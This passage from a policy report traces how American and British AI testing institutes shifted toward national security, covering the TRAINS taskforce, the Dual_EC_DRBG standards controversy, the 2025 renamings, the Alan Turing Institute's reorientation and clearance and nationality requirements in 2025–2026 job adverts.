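- the National Institutes of Health.

The members were to develop new tests and benchmarks, assess national-security risks together and run joint red-teaming exercises, in which experts try to make a model misbehave. The subjects included nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. This range was wider than the institute could cover with its own unclassified tests.

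One member laboratory, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), named Jessica Baweja, a research psychologist, and Nathan Hodas, who led its investment in generative AI, as its representatives (PNNL, 2024). Baweja expected the taskforce to evaluate models before their release. PNNL's choice suggests that TRAINS wanted AI researchers from the laboratories as well as weapons specialists, although one laboratory out of ten is slim evidence.

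Much less is known about what TRAINS produced. NIST updated its announcement in May 2026 to say that more than ten agencies were taking part, but it named no test, benchmark or finding. Outsiders can confirm only that the taskforce existed and grew, though it may have done a great deal of work described in classified or internal reports.

A civilian chair gave the institute influence over the agenda. It did not give the institute's staff access to the other members' secrets.

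### The precedent of Dual_EC_DRBG

NIST had worked closely with the NSA before, and one result did lasting damage to NIST's reputation. In 2006 it published a standard containing several methods for generating random numbers, which encryption software needs to make keys that an attacker can't guess. One of the methods, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA.

The method uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, and a secret number s that changes at every step. The generator multiplies Q by s and outputs most of the digits of the resulting point's x-coordinate. It then multiplies P by s, and the x-coordinate of that point becomes the next secret number. Someone who sees only the output should not be able to work out s.

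But whoever chose the points could have picked them so that P = dQ, for a number d that only they knew. That person could take one block of output, try the possibilities for the few missing digits and recover the point sQ. Multiplying it by d gives dsQ, which equals sP and so reveals the next secret number. The attacker can then predict all of the generator's later output. The output also had a slight statistical bias. This was a separate flaw, but removing it would have made the back door impractical to use.

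Cryptographers pointed out both problems during the drafting. NIST said it went ahead because the Defense Department was already using the algorithm and NIST's staff thought a back door unlikely, according to minutes attached to *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, 2014). The staff added a way for users to generate their own points, but still recommended the original ones and required them in any product seeking NIST's validation. NIST later conceded that its staff had asked whether a back door existed, when they should have asked whether to standardise an algorithm that could contain one.

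Questions about the algorithm's mathematical weakness were already public by 2007, but the disclosures of 2013 changed what people believed about the NSA's intentions. Press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, claimed that the agency had used its influence over NIST to insert a back door. The reports damaged NIST's standing among cryptographers, according to Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find*. About 70 government vendors were still using the algorithm that September, according to Nextgov's *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards* (2014).

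NIST removed the algorithm from the standard in April 2014. The agency cited its own evaluation and "a lack of public confidence in the algorithm", according to EPIC's *Tech Standard Dropped Because of Suspected NSA Influence* (2014).

Seven outside experts, including the cryptographer Ron Rivest, then examined how NIST had made the decision. Secrecy got in their way too. NIST could not give them its correspondence with the NSA until the NSA had reviewed it, and nobody from the NSA attended their main meeting. NIST also admitted that some of the NSA's comments on draft standards had never entered the public record. Using the experts' reports, the advisory committee recommended in July 2014 that NIST should:

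- document its decisions openly and use public competitions where appropriate;
- employ more cryptographers and draw on outside specialists;
- seek the NSA's advice only if it could assess that advice and reject it when necessary;
- review its duty to consult the NSA and ask for changes if the duty compromised its independence.

### How far the comparison holds

NIST depended on outside expertise in both cases. Its staff on the 2006 standard knew a different branch of cryptography and concentrated on that. In 2024 the institute had strong machine-learning researchers, but it needed the NSA for knowledge of real cyber operations and the Department of Energy for knowledge of nuclear weapons. The NSA also had mixed interests in both cases, because it protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones. An AI model that is very good at finding software flaws is therefore both a danger and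 a possible tool for the agency.

The possible harm is different, however, because the NSA designed the algorithm, while private companies build the AI models. A bad test could give officials false confidence in a model, but it would not put a hidden weakness into products around the world. Test results go out of date quickly as companies release new models, while old cryptographic standards can stay in use for years. The institute's own open tests also gave officials a second source of evidence, at least on cyberattacks and biology.

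A closer parallel would be a benchmark that security agencies help write and NIST publishes for companies to use. TRAINS had a mandate to develop benchmarks. Outsiders could inspect the questions in a published benchmark, but they would find it hard to notice a dangerous skill that the agencies had chosen not to measure.

Secrecy makes errors in classified testing harder to correct than the weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG, which cryptographers found because they could read the draft. Suppose the NSA concluded that a model gave hackers little help, while the institute's open tests suggested it gave them a lot. The institute's uncleared staff could report the disagreement, but they could not check the NSA's work for errors.

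The 2014 recommendations would therefore only partly work here. NIST could improve its review of a public algorithm by hiring any good cryptographer, but to assess a classified AI test it needs specialists who also have clearances and whom the responsible agency is willing to admit. In his memorandum, Biden told the State, Defense, Justice, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies to use faster clearance procedures, where appropriate, to recruit AI talent. He did not include the Commerce Department, perhaps only because that passage concerned agencies adopting AI for their own security work. Commerce could still sponsor clearances for the institute's staff, but it had no equivalent instruction to speed them up.

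## 2025: both governments make national security the stated purpose

The governments that took office in Britain in July 2024 and the United States in January 2025 each renamed the AI institute they had inherited. Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June. Both wanted testing to focus on national security risks, though only the British name mentions security. Neither announced any change to clearance or nationality rules.

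| | UK, February 2025 | US, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Added | A criminal misuse team; tests of models from any country | Assessments of rival countries' AI; opposition to foreign regulation of American technology |
| Dropped | Any focus on bias or freedom of speech | The word "safety"; any mention of models acting autonomously |
| Kept | Research on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control | Unclassified testing, voluntary agreements with companies, a home in NIST |
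| Partners named | Home Office, Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the White House science office, the intelligence agencies |

### The British renaming

Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", but his department also announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The two statements are compatible if the institute had done little on those subjects. Its first published results, in May 2024, did not cover bias. But it had brought in people to design tests of AI's effects on society, so the government was probably ending work that had barely started.

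Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, that his department would deal with bias through other programmes. He gave the example of the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports technical and social solutions to discrimination.

The government gave four partners a role:

- the Home Office would work with the new criminal misuse team, including on the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse;
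- Dstl, the Ministry of Defence's science organisation, would help assess "dual-use" scientific abilities, which are useful both in ordinary research and in weapons work;
- the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, would contribute its expertise on cyberattacks;
- LASR, a government initiative that brings together universities, companies and officials, would work alongside the institute.

Only the criminal misuse team was clearly new. The government announced the Dstl partnership as a future one, but Kyle wrote in his letter that the institute's scientists were already working closely with the laboratory. The head of GCHQ had sat on the advisory board since 2023.

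In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle also said he had instructed the institute to test models, open or closed, wherever they came from. The instruction came a few weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised the industry with a strong model. He added that Britain could not discuss the results publicly but would share them with allies, whereas in 2024 the institute had published scores with the models' names removed. Kyle gave no reason for the new limit. The results may have been classified, or the government may have had diplomatic or commercial reasons for not discussing a foreign company's product.

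Kyle kept the research broader than misuse by criminals and hostile states. He told the conference that losing control of advanced AI would be "catastrophic", and that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how it could happen. People who had joined to work on that problem could therefore carry on under the new name.

### American job losses before the renaming

The American institute lost staff before anyone announced a new mission for it. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in early February 2025. Later that month, American news outlets reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 people, mainly recent hires on probation.

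These events had causes other than the change of mission. Kelly had come from President Biden's White House, and such senior officials often leave when the presidency changes hands. The planned dismissals were part of President Trump's effort to shrink the whole federal workforce, which began with probationary staff because they have fewer legal protections. Almost everyone at the institute was still on probation in March, so it was unusually exposed to cuts made regardless of what people worked on. There seems to be no public count of how many of the institute's own staff lost their jobs.

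Some officials may also have welcomed the cuts because they disliked the institute's work on safety. The timing alone doesn't show whether they did. But the plan covered NIST's recent hires in general, so it is weak evidence of a decision about the institute, which is only a small part of NIST.

### The American renaming

Lutnick gave the centre six tasks in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). Several continued the institute's existing work, such as making voluntary agreements with AI developers and helping to write guidelines on the security of AI systems. The centre also remained the industry's main point of contact in government.

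The new tasks mostly concerned other countries. The centre would compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, track the adoption of foreign systems, and check them for backdoors and other hidden malicious behaviour. It would also represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation". That last task is closer to trade diplomacy than to testing, and a machine-learning researcher would have little to contribute to it.

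In his explanation, Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and said that these standards would no longer limit innovators. He then promised that the centre would keep commercial AI secure to "our national security standards". In an opinion piece the next day, Carvao (2025) called this language "somewhat contradictory".

Lutnick told the centre to lead "unclassified evaluations" of AI capabilities that might threaten national security. Biden's memorandum of October 2024 had given the institute the same kind of work to lead, and left the classified tests to the NSA and the Department of Energy. In January 2026 the House Science Committee (2026) still listed unclassified evaluations among the centre's duties.

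The new purpose therefore did not make the centre's work secret. An engineer without a clearance could still run its open tests, but Lutnick's statement did not require the centre to publish the results.

The list of risks also changed, though less noticeably. Lutnick wanted the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". He did not mention tests of models acting autonomously, which Biden had also assigned to the centre, although "such as" left room for them. Kyle, by contrast, had stressed the loss of human control four months earlier.

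### What the AI Action Plan asked of the centre

Seven weeks after the renaming, the Trump administration set out its wider AI policy in the White House's *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025). It gave the centre a much longer list of jobs, including to:

- lead evaluations of advanced models for national-security risks, with the developers and with agencies expert in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons;
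- lead assessments of adversaries' AI systems, including their use in critical infrastructure;
- build and update national-security tests with security agencies and research institutions;
- help the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies set technical standards for high-security data centres;
- advise on a standard for reliable AI within the intelligence agencies, and help prepare for AI failures and attacks.

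Some of these jobs are hard to do entirely in the open. Biden's memorandum had left nuclear tests entirely to the Department of Energy. The White House now wanted the centre to lead evaluations covering nuclear weapons, with help from agencies that had the expertise. It did not explain which parts would be classified or how many of the centre's staff would need clearances. The data-centre standards are meant to stop the most capable foreign governments, and engineers would presumably design better defences with access to intelligence on how those governments attack.

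Five months after the reports of mass dismissals at NIST, the White House also told federal agencies, naming the centre among them, to prioritise recruiting leading AI researchers. The passage on recruitment includes neither faster clearances nor an exception to the citizenship rule, the two changes that would have most widened the pool of candidates.

An action plan of this kind contains recommendations but no funding. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) welcomed the section on national-security evaluations but wrote that the plan's value would depend on later executive orders and on what agencies did with it.

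### Supporters and critics of the change

Supporters made three main arguments, and later evidence supports some more than others. One was that a security focus gave researchers a clear scientific task. Kyle said researchers should not decide what counts as bias because they "are not politicians". Ian Hogarth, who still chaired the British institute, said it had focused on security from the start.

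This argument is more convincing for Britain, where research on chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control makes a fairly coherent programme, even with crime added. The American centre was supposed to test models, help write voluntary standards, measure the adoption of Chinese AI, advise on data centres and argue against foreign regulation. Those are many duties for a small organisation, and its task is not obviously clearer than it was in 2024.

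Supporters also expected political backing. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written just after Lutnick's announcement, Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation took the survival of the institute's core mission as a sign of support from both parties. In *The Trump Administration’s AI Action Plan*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, praised the emphasis on evaluations led by the centre.

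They were largely right about survival. The British institute kept its name and work after Kyle left the technology post in September 2025. By 2026 it had moved from his old department to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, according to the AI Security Institute's official page. In September 2026 the government made Jade Leung, one of the institute's early recruits, both its vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). The American centre also survived, but in 2026 the White House gave security agencies part of the testing the centre had been leading. A stronger link to national security may have protected the centre while making it easier for those agencies to take over its work.

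The third argument was that researchers who worked on security would get more help from the agencies that held secret material. Both governments announced closer cooperation, but neither promised that the researchers would see this material, and renaming an institute does not change the need-to-know rule.

Critics in Britain worried most about what the institute would stop doing. One told UKAuthority that he was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias out of the institute's scope, and that a range of harms to people and society might go unaddressed (UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*). Kyle answered that his department would cover bias elsewhere. This is only a partial answer, because a funding competition can pay for good research on discrimination but does not give researchers early access to unreleased models, which was the institute's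 main advantage.

However, the loss was narrower than some critics feared. In December 2025, researchers from the institute and several universities published a large study in *Science* on how chatbots change people's political opinions, a subject that concerns society as much as security. The institute's official mission in 2026, to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, is also broad enough to include such work. The critics do seem to have been right about bias, since the government had explicitly ruled out work on it.

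The AI Now Institute, an American research group, objected instead to the partnership with Dstl, which it saw as a turn towards using advanced AI in defence and national security. It warned that if armed forces relied on AI models, the models' weaknesses could endanger security (AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*). Kyle had described Dstl's role as assessing what models could do, not deploying them. But Dstl is a Ministry of Defence laboratory with obvious uses for that knowledge, and the announcement did not limit those uses.

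In the United States, official concern about the content of AI answers shifted from rights and bias to Chinese influence. In the Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on managing AI risks. It also asked the centre to examine whether Chinese models repeated Communist Party talking points. The centre tested DeepSeek's models for this in a September 2025 evaluation, which also compared their abilities and security with those of American models. It published the results, so the new interest in foreign rivals did produce some open work.

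### The Alan Turing Institute as a comparison

The British government tried to turn an existing research body, the Alan Turing Institute, towards security. The institute is a charity, not part of the government, but it depends heavily on public money. David Cameron's government set it up in 2015 as the national institute for data science, and it added AI to its remit in 2017. It worked on health, the environment and national security, and in 2024 the previous government gave it a £100 million grant.

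In July 2025 Kyle wrote to the Alan Turing Institute's chair, Doug Gurr, that the institute should prioritise defence, national security and "sovereign capabilities", meaning technology that Britain controls itself. He also suggested new leaders and tied further investment to his plan, according to the BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence*. Kyle could instruct the AI Security Institute directly because it belonged to his department, but he had no such authority over the Turing Institute, a charity, so he used its funding to put pressure on it.

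The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, similarly argued that the Alan Turing Institute had spread itself too thinly and neglected defence, according to UKTech News' *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from ground up, says think tank* (2025).

#### How staff responded

At the end of 2024, 93 Turing employees had already signed a letter of no confidence in the institute's leaders. In August 2025 a group of staff anonymously warned the Charity Commission, which regulates charities, that the Turing might collapse if the government withdrew its grant. They also accused its leaders of misusing public funds and presiding over a "toxic internal culture", according to the BBC's *Staff fear UK's Turing AI Institute at risk of collapse*. By early September the commission had opened a compliance case.

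Much of the complaint concerned spending and management rather than military research, and the complainants agreed with Kyle that the institute needed new leaders. Gurr replied that the Turing would "step up at a time of national need" but that defence should not be its "sole focus", and that some work on health and the environment would continue. The whistleblowers called the response "performative" (BBC's *UK's Turing AI Institute responds to staff anger about defence focus*).

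The chief executive, Jean Innes, announced her resignation in September, as Civil Society's *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure* (2025) reported. The prime minister moved Kyle to another post the same month, but the institute kept its new direction. Its board asked Blythe Crawford, a former air force commodore, how the institute could best support the government's plans for AI in defence and intelligence. The institute also started a programme to protect energy, transport and other essential services from cyberattacks.

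The Alan Turing Institute's managers had evidently decided on most of its project cuts before Kyle's letter, though the letter may have influenced which projects survived. In April 2025, three months before the letter, the institute's chief scientist had said that only 22 of its 104 projects would continue, which meant shedding 82. Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* nevertheless links the letter to the closure, completion or spinning out of 78 projects.

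#### Its position in 2026

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public funding body, published a review of the Alan Turing Institute in April 2026. The reviewers found clear scientific excellence but judged the institute's strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory". They recommended a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core (UKRI, *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*).

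The Turing's new chief executive, George Williamson, previously ran His Majesty's Government Communications Centre (HMGCC), which develops specialist technology for national security. HMGCC announced his move in May 2026. In October, Stan (2026) reported in *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off* that Williamson had made "national resilience" the institute's main focus, from guarding critical systems to detecting disinformation backed by foreign states. Williamson also doubted the figures that some people in the industry give for the chance of AI wiping out humanity. The AI Security Institute, by contrast, kept loss of control on its agenda.

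By the end of November a review had found "positive progress" on value for money, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026).

#### Research posts that require DV eligibility

In June 2026 the Alan Turing Institute advertised for a researcher in its Offensive Security Unit, part of LASR. The unit designs and tests new ways to use AI in cyberattacks, so the government can prepare for them before enemies use them. Applicants had to be eligible for DV clearance but did not need to hold it.

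The advert required a cover letter stating:

- every current nationality and the applicant's nationality at birth;
- the country, county and town of birth;
- whether the applicant had lived in the UK for the past ten years, with an explanation of any time elsewhere.

Government defence and security partners, which the Turing did not name, would then run a check before the formal vetting. The Civil Service nationality rules do not apply to a charity's employees, but these partners impose their own restrictions. The Turing warned that previous nationalities, foreign connections and place of birth could limit who could do the job. Luc, the hypothetical British candidate with French nationality and parents in Lyon, might therefore fail this check, though he could take almost any post in the Civil Service.

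The defence programme's residence terms were slightly more generous. Many of its posts typically require five to ten years of continuous residence, which can be in the UK or another NATO country. This would not help Helen, because she spent four years in Switzerland, which is not a NATO member.

The post paid between £45,505 and £51,465 on a two-year contract. The unit did not require deep knowledge of machine learning, perhaps because few people who have it also have hacking experience, are eligible for DV and would accept that salary. It wanted evidence of past research, such as publications or open-source tools. It said the work would lead to prototypes, technical reports and briefings for government partners, and did not mention academic papers.

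Kyle's letter probably did not create these restrictions. The Turing already had centres for defence AI and cyber defence, and the conditions come from partners whose secrets need protection whatever the institute's strategy. But a larger defence programme would put more of the institute's jobs under them. Six of the ten vacancies shown with the June advert were in the defence and national security directorate.

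The institute also continued research outside that directorate. In October 2026 it advertised a permanent post for a leading scientist to develop British language models, with a salary of at least £96,000. The post was in fundamental research, but the scientist would apply the work in classified or otherwise sensitive settings "where required", according to the Alan Turing Institute's *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*.

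## 2025 to 2026: what the job adverts required, team by team

The formal rules on clearance and nationality did not change when the institutes were renamed, but each institute still had to decide how to apply them to each job. The adverts are the best public record of those decisions. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) set its strictest requirements for chemistry and biology researchers and opened many other technical posts to any nationality. The American centre hired only US citizens, and for at least two posts in 2026 it considered only people who already had a Top Secret clearance with SCI access.

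The three British adverts from 2025 survive as undated copies on commercial job sites, so their dates are approximate. The British adverts from 2026 are dated by their application deadlines, except for the last one, which was online in November.

| Team and role | Date | Nationality | Clearance | UK residence | Did the job depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK chemistry and biology: scientist or engineer, biological and chemical models | About May 2025 | UK nationals only | DV | Not stated | Yes, throughout |
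| UK chemistry and biology: research scientist | About October 2025 | "Largely" UK nationals | DV | Not stated | Yes, throughout |
| UK strategic awareness: research scientist | About October 2025 | Not stated | SC; DV if asked | At least 2 years | Yes |
| UK model transparency: scientist or engineer | June 2026 | Any may apply | BPSS; CTC eligibility preferred | Not stated | On BPSS only |
| UK security engineering: research engineer | July 2026 | Any may apply | SC | Normally 5 years | Yes, before starting |
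| UK chemistry and biology: research scientist, biological models | September 2026 | Any may apply, under the general terms | SC and DV | Normally 5 years for SC, about 10 for DV | Yes, throughout |
| UK cyber and autonomous systems: expression of interest | November 2026 | Any may apply | BPSS; CTC eligibility preferred | Not stated | On BPSS only |
| US applied systems: research scientist | December 2025 | US citizens | None stated | Not applicable | Not stated |
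| US cyber: senior offence specialist | February 2026 | US citizens | Top Secret with SCI | Not applicable | Yes, before applying |
| US biological AI models: evaluations scientist | February 2026 | US citizens | None stated | Not applicable | Not stated |
| US frontier assessment: member of technical staff | Undated | US citizens | None stated | Not applicable | Not stated |
| US chemistry and biology: lead for language-model evaluations | May 2026 | US citizens | Top Secret with SCI | Not applicable | Yes, before applying |

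### Chemistry and biology at the British institute

In May 2024 the institute advertised for a researcher on specialised biology and chemistry models under the ordinary nationality rules, with nothing stricter than BPSS. About a year later, UK AISI's *Research Scientist/Engineer, Biological and Chemical Models* restricted a very similar job to UK nationals and required the recruit to maintain DV while in the post. The recruit would write code to test AI models that design proteins or predict their structure. The institute had probably tightened its rules for the whole team. Its earlier DV post, for a technical lead, might have been strict only because the lead dealt with security officials, but this was a hands-on coding job.

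In about October 2025, the same UK AISI team advertised for a *Research Scientist* to do quite different work: define which AI capabilities would signal a greater risk, consider what a chatbot should refuse to answer, and advise AI companies on biosecurity. Much of that involves talking to people in companies and universities who have no British clearance. The institute still required DV, citing the sensitivity of its work.

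The advert also said that this requirement overrode the usual openness to all nationalities, because DV was "largely restricted to UK nationals". That wording confuses vetting with the separate rule that reserves some posts for UK nationals. An Australian who had lived in London for fifteen years might pass DV but could not take a reserved post, and the advert did not make clear which rule applied.

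By September 2026 the terms had changed again. UK AISI's *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio* advert required SC before appointment and DV as well. DV could apparently follow after the start date, which would let someone begin work months earlier. But a researcher could leave a company, spend half a year at the institute and then lose the job over something that came up in the DV interview.

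The institute did not limit this post to UK nationals. Its general terms encouraged people of any nationality to apply, although it attaches the same terms to most of its adverts and may not have adapted them for this one. The application form asked whether candidates were citizens of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia or New Zealand, the members of the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance. If the institute had wanted only British citizens, it would have had little reason to ask about the other four countries.

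Any relaxation would have helped few people, because the institute also warned that DV typically requires around ten years of UK residence. Rafael, the hypothetical Brazilian with eight years in Britain, would be about two years short even if his nationality were no obstacle.

The institute said the team would work more deeply than ever with AI companies, the drug industry and the security services over the next twelve months, which may explain why it kept such strict terms. Although the vetting was more intrusive, the salary range was £65,000 to £145,000, the same as for researchers who needed only BPSS.

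### Technical posts open to any nationality

The model transparency team studies whether AI models can recognise that someone is testing them, or hide their reasoning. In its June 2026 *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advert for the team, UK AISI required only BPSS, preferred people eligible for CTC and encouraged applicants of any nationality.

The work still involved confidential material. The team had access to several AI companies' reasoning traces, the working that a model writes out before it answers, and reviewed companies' safety arguments before they decided whether to release a model. So the institute evidently did not treat commercial secrets as a reason to require government clearance. The team shared its findings with companies, British officials and allied governments, and published some of them.

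UK AISI's cyber team tests how well models can break into simulated networks, examined Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before release, and works with GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre. Its *Expression of Interest- Cyber & Autonomous Systems Team* nevertheless had the same light security terms as the model transparency advert, so working with an intelligence agency did not automatically bring a clearance requirement. However, this was a general invitation to experts, not a vacancy, and the institute reserves the right to ask for more in particular adverts.

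One plausible reason for the gap between cyber and biology is that security researchers already publish so much about software flaws and how to exploit them that building a demanding hacking test doesn't require secret knowledge. A detailed finding about how a model helps someone design a pathogen is dangerous whoever holds it, and a software update can't remove the danger.

### The posts that required SC

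Two British posts fell between these extremes, for different reasons. UK AISI's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness* advert required SC and a willingness to undergo DV later. The strategic awareness team forecasts AI progress, tracks "national security indicators" and writes briefs for senior decision makers. Its staff presumably need to see some of the same secret reporting as those decision makers.

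In July 2026, the AI Security Institute sought a security engineer to build and protect the computing platform on which other teams run their tests, including its passwords, encryption keys and access controls. The engineer might never read a secret file, but control of the platform could give them access to every team's data, so vetting them protects the whole institute.

The two adverts gave different residence periods for the same clearance: at least two years for strategic awareness and normally five for security engineering. Central guidance sets no period, so three explanations are possible:

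- two years may be the minimum and five the norm, in which case both statements are accurate;
- the institute may have raised its standard between 2025 and 2026;
- the two teams may have agreed different terms with the vetting staff.

A change over time seems slightly more likely than a difference between teams, because the September 2026 biological models advert contains the same five-year sentence as the engineering advert. But there is only one SC advert from 2025 to compare them with, and it is a copy.

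The difference matters a great deal to people who moved to Britain for this work. An American who arrived in summer 2023 to join the taskforce would have met the two-year condition in 2025, but would still have been two years short of the five-year one in July 2026. Helen, the British researcher returning from Zurich, could expect to reach SC in January 2029 under the two-year condition, three years sooner than under the five-year one.

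### Citizenship and clearance at the American centre

The American centre required US citizenship for jobs in all six teams: agent security, applied systems, chemistry and biology, cyber, frontier assessment, and partnerships. The requirement appears in NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, last updated in September 2026, when none of the teams was hiring. The requirement is stricter than the law, which lets some green-card holders take excepted posts. A copy of NIST's *Research Engineer/Scientist, Agent Security* notice on a commercial job site also limits that post to US citizens.

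NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*, open in December 2025, advertised a research scientist job at the centre that required US citizenship but did not mention a clearance. The scientist would study how AI systems perform in workplaces and other real settings, and would write papers for publication.

The frontier assessment team's work was closer to national security. Its recruit would measure what American and foreign models could do and help other teams assess the risks of cyberattacks, biological harm and chemical weapons. NIST's notice listed a drug test and a confidential financial disclosure as requirements, but no clearance. A researcher without clearance could build the tests and the software that runs them, while cleared colleagues compared the results with intelligence. NIST might also have sponsored a clearance after hiring someone, without mentioning it in the notice.

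Two other posts had much stricter terms. NIST's *Senior Cyber Offense Specialist* (2026) notice was open for two weeks in February. The specialist would relate the centre's test results to the methods of real attackers and brief senior officials. Because the duties needed "immediate access to classified intelligence", NIST considered only people with a current Top Secret clearance and SCI access. In May, it set the same condition for its *Biologist, Lead for Large Language Model Chemical-Biological Security Evaluations* post.

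The American versions of Helen and Luc could not have applied for these jobs because neither has been through the vetting. Both are citizens and could probably pass it.

NIST worded the condition more loosely in a 2026 notice for a job protecting its own research from theft, asking for someone "able to obtain and maintain" the same clearance. The stricter wording saved months of vetting but excluded people the centre might have wanted. The biologist needed a year's experience testing AI systems for chemical and biological risks, and much of that work takes place in AI companies and research groups whose staff may never have needed a clearance.

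NIST advertised both posts under a special hiring power for occupations with a "severe shortage of candidates". Many Americans have SCI access, but probably few of them have tested a language model's knowledge of pathogens.

In the cyber and frontier assessment notices, NIST also warned that it might impose a one-year trial period, after which the job would end unless officials certified in writing that continued employment "advances the public interest". A scientist leaving a secure university post might well worry more about this than about the drug test.

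### The same work under different rules

The clearest difference between the two countries is in biology. NIST's *AI Evaluations Scientist, Biological AI Models* notice of February 2026 and the British advert of that September describe nearly the same job, in which the recruit would test specialised models that design or analyse biological molecules and judge what the results meant for security. The British institute wanted SC and DV clearance, while NIST named no clearance and asked for evidence such as numerous scientific publications.

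The American centre seems to have required clearance only for jobs that involved contact with intelligence. It required clearance for the lead who would coordinate chemical and biological evaluations across government, but not for the scientist who would run the biological models. The British institute applied one rule to its whole chemistry and biology team, which makes it easier for colleagues to discuss a worrying result because all of them can eventually be told about it. The American approach leaves more jobs open to citizens straight from university, but those hired without clearance may not learn why a colleague thinks a result matters.

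The pattern was different in cyber, where the British team invited people of any nationality with only BPSS and the American centre wanted SCI access. These two are less alike, though, because the American notice was for one specialist who would bring in classified knowledge, while the British invitation covered engineers and researchers at every level.

### What the adverts leave out

Each advert gives the terms of one vacancy. Neither institute seems to have published how many of its staff hold each clearance, so outsiders cannot tell whether a twentieth or a third of the British institute's staff have DV. A researcher who joined with BPSS in 2024 may have gained SC since. The adverts also don't show how the institute used its discretion, for example how often its preference for people eligible for CTC decided between two good candidates.

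The adverts also don't show when a successful applicant fails DV, or gives up waiting and stays at a company, because the institute can advertise again without explaining why. The British institute advertised chemistry and biology posts at least three times in about sixteen months. The team said it was growing, but it may also have struggled to fill the posts.

The largest loss may be of people who never applied, whom recruitment statistics would not count. A virologist from Toronto who read in 2025 that DV was largely for UK nationals would have had little reason to apply. An American biologist at an AI company, without a clearance, might have stopped reading at "must possess a current TS/SCI clearance".

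### Ways to contribute without an ordinary government job

British adverts in 2026 still mentioned secondment, but mainly in a note that benefits might differ. The AI Security Institute invited outside experts on controlling AI agents to register their interest, and said it might suggest a role in "a related government team".

The American centre could employ only citizens, so it had more reason to work with people it did not employ. In December 2025, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* offered federal jobs, guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with non-profits.

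Guest researchers work at NIST but are not its employees, so President Ford's 1976 order on federal appointments does not apply to them. NIST describes its associates, who also include students, postdoctoral fellows and contractors, as "essential partners" with niche skills. About 500 of the nearly 6,000 people at NIST in early 2026 were international guest researchers, according to an official's estimate in Boulder Reporting Lab's *At Boulder's NIST, three-year cap on international researchers sparks fears* (2026). NIST in general was therefore open to foreign guest researchers. The centre's invitation named no nationality rule, but there seems to be no public record of a foreign guest working at the centre.

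Research associateships were a narrower route into the applied systems team, which took part in a programme that the National Academies, a scientific advisory body, run for researchers in federal laboratories. The programme accepted applications in February and August. The team's work suited visiting researchers because it included peer-reviewed papers on how to measure AI. NIST's careers page has no information on whether foreigners could apply for these associateships, and its citizenship rule applies to "employment", which may or may not include them.

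Federal hiring rules do not apply to researchers employed by a non-profit. A foreign researcher with the right to work in the United States could design an open test at a non-profit, and the centre could use it. Secret work would still require clearance. In June 2025 the research organisation RAND listed its *Research Lead, AI Biosecurity Evaluations* post at Secret level on a job site for cleared staff, although nothing in the listing connects the post to the centre.

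### How NIST tightened its rules for foreign researchers

Within weeks of the centre's invitation to guest researchers, NIST began to restrict foreign guests across the whole agency. It had already made its research-security rules stricter in 2025. The main steps were:

- **2025.** NIST added a risk matrix to its research-security framework. Affiliations with universities or military bodies in seven countries, including China, Russia and Iran, now counted as signs of high risk, as Boulder Reporting Lab (2026) reported.
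- **January 2026.** NIST barred foreign associates from its laboratories after 7 p.m., at weekends and on federal holidays unless a federal employee escorted them, according to a source in Boulder Reporting Lab's *Representatives press NIST for answers on limits to international researchers* (2026).
- **Late January.** Managers began to tell staff about a limit for international students and postdoctoral researchers: two years, with a possible extension of one. The acting director, Craig Burkhardt, would approve each agreement personally.
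- **17 February.** NIST said publicly that it was developing new criteria but had not finalised them.
- **6 March.** Burkhardt told researchers by email that there was no explicit ban on foreign associates and no mandatory time limit.

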